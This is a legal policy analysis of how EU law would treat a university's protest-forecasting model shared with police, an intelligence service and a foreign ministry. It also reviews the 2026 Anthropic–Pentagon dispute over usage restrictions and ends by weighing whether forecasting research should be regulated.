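The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places few limits on researchers while they build and test a model. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". That exemption ends when police start using the model to plan patrols. Calling the patrols a trial probably wouldn't restore the exemption, because the Act's separate exemption for pre-release research does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

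Even then, the Act would barely restrict police who used a plain city forecast to decide which square to fill with officers. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits, so it does not cover forecasts about a city. The Act also places extra duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, but the entries for police cover tools that assess people, such as their risk of offending, and not forecasts about places.

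The legal position changes if the police combine the forecast with personal files. For example, the model might predict unrest in one city on Friday, and the police might hold records on 2,000 people who attended earlier protests there. If they combine the two, the Act's requirements depend on what the software predicts and what evidence it uses.

| Prediction | Evidence | Position under the AI Act |
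|---|---|---|
| Unrest in the city on Friday | News and past protests | Neither banned nor high-risk |
| A named person will commit a crime there | Age, address and attendance at past protests | Banned since February 2025 |
| A named person is involved in planning an attack | The same, plus a message offering to bring petrol bombs | Allowed as support for an officer's own assessment, but high-risk |
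| A named person will attend a lawful protest | Phone location and attendance at past protests | Outside the ban, and possibly not high-risk |

The third row is lawful because the ban has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". It is less clear how much other evidence the police must add before a score no longer rests "solely" on profiling. The last row is the most worrying for protesters. Attending a lawful protest is not a crime, so a model that predicts who will attend does not predict crime, but a government that wanted to keep people at home could use its output.

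The Act requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they use one. If the police did the joining themselves, Article 25 would pass most of the university's duties to them, because they would have changed the system's purpose. None of these duties apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the police can run the system in the third row without these safeguards.

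Penalties are also uncertain. Riebe and colleagues mention fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

The Act also covers only AI, and its recital 12 excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". It would therefore not apply if a European police force copied the rule from Xinjiang under which high electricity use prompts a visit.

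Data protection law would probably be a bigger obstacle. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that it applies alongside the AI Act. It covers personal data whether or not the software counts as AI. The EU's data protection directive for police allows them to process information about someone's political opinions only where "strictly necessary". A file of people who attended protests would often reveal such opinions. The forecast itself contains no personal data, so this protection starts only when somebody combines the forecast with such a file.

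### The intelligence service at home

The AI Act does not cover the second copy. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so even the Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling does not apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor working for the service would also be covered by the exclusion.

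The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. Under the same recital, a system that serves both national security and ordinary policing falls under the Act, so the police could not avoid it by using the intelligence service's system. But a government can often describe a violent protest as a threat to public order or to national security, whichever suits it, and outsiders would rarely have enough information to object.

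The EU's Court of Justice has limited national security exceptions in one respect. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the court can review duties a state imposes on private companies in a field covered by EU law, even if their purpose is national security. If the service wanted to combine the forecast with phone records, the court could review a law forcing telephone companies to hand them over. This limit would not apply to the university's sharing of its model, because the university gave it away voluntarily.

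The service would still have to obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows interference with privacy for national security only when it is "necessary in a democratic society". People can invoke these limits only if they find out that the service has a file on them.

### The foreign interior ministry

Whether the AI Act applies depends mostly on where a system is used. Under Article 2(1), set out in DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act*, it covers providers who put a system into service "in the Union", users located there, and outsiders whose systems' output is used there. A ministry outside the Union that runs the model in its own country falls into none of these groups. The university could send that ministry a system that scores individuals, although the Act would forbid the university to supply the same system to police in the university's own country.

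If the ministry used the forecasts to watch exiles demonstrating in Berlin, the Act would formally apply, but a European regulator would have no practical way to inspect the ministry's computers.

Export law seems more promising. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls exports of dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military uses, so it does not apply to the two copies that stay in the country. City forecasts of unrest are not on its list of controlled items. However, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that Article 5 lets authorities control unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that may be intended for use "in connection with internal repression" or serious violations of human rights.

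An interior ministry that used the forecast to arrest organisers before a march would be committing internal repression. But Article 5 applies only if the item is also a cyber-surveillance item, which the regulation defines as "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". WorldECR's *EU Council approves new guidelines on cyber-surveillance export controls* (2024) quotes this definition from guidelines that EU governments approved in October 2024. The university designed its model to forecast events in cities, so the model almost certainly falls outside the definition, regardless of how the ministry intends to use it.

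A version with an audit trail back to individual messages, like the one in EMBERS, would be a closer case. If the university had built the trail so that the ministry could secretly follow organisers, the clause would probably apply. But the university could say it built the trail so that analysts could check the alerts.

Even when an item meets the definition, the control depends largely on what the exporter knows. Cassidy Levy Kent's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters* explains that an exporter who is aware of an intended repressive use must notify its national authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence. Member states can extend the control to exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use. Without that extension, a university that asked few questions might more easily claim that it was unaware, though the guidelines expect exporters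 to investigate. In the gravest cases, the EU has also restricted sales of some surveillance equipment through sanctions, according to the Council of the EU.

Publishing the model might exempt it from the EU's control list, which Riebe and colleagues note excludes software "within the public domain". This was written for listed items, while Article 5 is about unlisted ones, so the exclusion does not settle whether the university could publish a tool that met the surveillance definition. Neither control covers a city forecast, so if the university published the code, the foreign ministry could download it like anyone else.

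The controls can also fail for items they clearly cover. Riebe and colleagues cite FinFisher, German spyware that the Turkish government used in 2016 and 2017 although Germany had not approved its export. They also mention loopholes for surveillance sold as a service. Similarly, a university could keep the model on its own computers and email the ministry a daily forecast. Export law covers items, software and technology, and it is doubtful that a list of cities and dates would count as any of these.

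### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that bears more directly on protest. Its Article 5 requires states to protect people's "fair access to and participation in public debate". Police use of forecasts to keep peaceful demonstrators out of a city would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

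The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Twenty countries had signed it by late October, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratification.

Even then, the treaty would change little for the three recipients. States need not apply it to activities that protect "national security interests", although these must still respect international human rights law, so the intelligence service's obligations would stay roughly the same. The foreign ministry would have duties only if its own state had joined. The EU has declared that it will implement the treaty for private companies through the AI Act, which has the gaps already described. The treaty might matter most to the police, because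 it would apply to them as a public authority and does not exempt forecasts about places.

### What a supplier can refuse

Where the law permits a transfer, the university can still refuse it or set conditions. Some German universities have a "civil clause" for this purpose. The one at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which Riebe and colleagues quote, requires research to "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes". But police forces and interior ministries are civilian bodies, so the clause would more clearly rule out giving the model to an army that wanted to protect villages than to a ministry that wanted to break up marches, unless the university decided that breaking up marches was not a "peaceful" goal.

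Suppliers can write more specific terms, as ACLED and Twitter did for their data. A powerful state may object to such terms, as the US Department of War (the Pentagon) did in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or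 might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law was not enough. It also thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first argument applies just as well to Europe, where the use in the last row of the table above is lawful under the AI Act partly because the Act's drafters were thinking about crime.

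The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. It also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum behind the designation, cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's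 business but creates uncertainty if it sells the armed forces a critical tool and keeps control over its lawful uses.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
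| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, and its motives did not matter |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | No, and any error did no harm |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The two rulings differ mainly on why the Pentagon acted. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, which defines the risk more narrowly. In California, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. The appeals court considered Anthropic's refusal to sign a sufficient explanation.

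The courts also differed on how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The appeals court said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones for ever. It read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law to cover this, even if done openly and with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

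CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a means of coercing contractors. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same concern, that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. The Pentagon, however, has an obvious interest in tools that will work during an operation. Lin did not dispute that interest and, as MeriTalk reports, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the wider punishment.

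On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

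The terms in dispute would do little to prevent the misuse of forecasts, whoever wins. Lin's order describes them as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. The terms protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and a project like EMBERS would probably have counted as permitted analysis of foreign intelligence. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal can delay a government, but it will not protect people for long if a competitor accepts the contract.

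### Whether to regulate forecasting research

European law restricts the three identical copies of the model very unevenly. It is strictest with the domestic police, whom courts and journalists can already monitor more easily than the intelligence service or the foreign ministry. It hardly restricts a forecast about a place until someone combines it with personal files, which the intelligence service and the foreign ministry can do outside the scope of the AI Act. Export law might have restricted the ministry's use, but its controls depend first on what a tool was designed for and only then on what the buyer intends to do with it.

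The best argument for tighter rules is that nobody in Europe can intervene after the transfer. Before it hands over the model, the university can ask what the ministry wants it for, remove the audit trail or refuse. Afterwards it will probably never learn what the ministry did with it. A new rule could require universities and companies to notify their government before they give unpublished forecasting software, or custom work on it, to a foreign police force, interior ministry or intelligence service, whether or not the software tracks individuals. Even a bad forecast could do harm, because AI can give policing "a veneer of technical objectivity and fairness", as the civil liberties group Statewatch warns in *Cop out*, its critique of the AI Act.

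The argument against such rules is that they would mostly burden researchers rather than the states that might misuse forecasts. Misuse of forecasts from VIEWS and EMBERS is so far only a fear. Harm from the Xinjiang platform is documented, but European limits on forecasting research would not have affected that platform. A ministry that cannot get a university's model can hire a company or copy the method from a published paper. Researchers might also stop publishing code, and outsiders could then no longer find errors like the blurred VIEWS forecasts on the Somali border.

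Earlier attempts to control software support this worry. The United States restricted exports of encryption after the Second World War, but civilian demand grew with the internet, activists undermined the controls, and the government eventually exempted mass-market products. When governments added intrusion software to their export lists in 2013, security companies complained that vague definitions threatened their research on defensive tools. Riebe and colleagues, who describe both episodes, also observe that harmful uses are hard to assess in basic research but become clearer as a technology develops.

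The case against new rules seems clearly stronger than the case for them when published research forecasts violence at the resolution of a city or a map square, since such forecasts add little to what a state already knows. A duty to notify export authorities of private transfers to foreign security agencies seems justified on balance, because it would affect few researchers and add little to their work. It would not stop a determined ministry, but it would give the authorities a chance to object and leave a record for anyone who later tried to find out where the ministry's software came from. Such a duty could not easily extend to a member state's own intelligence service, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Only national parliaments and courts can control that service's use of the software.
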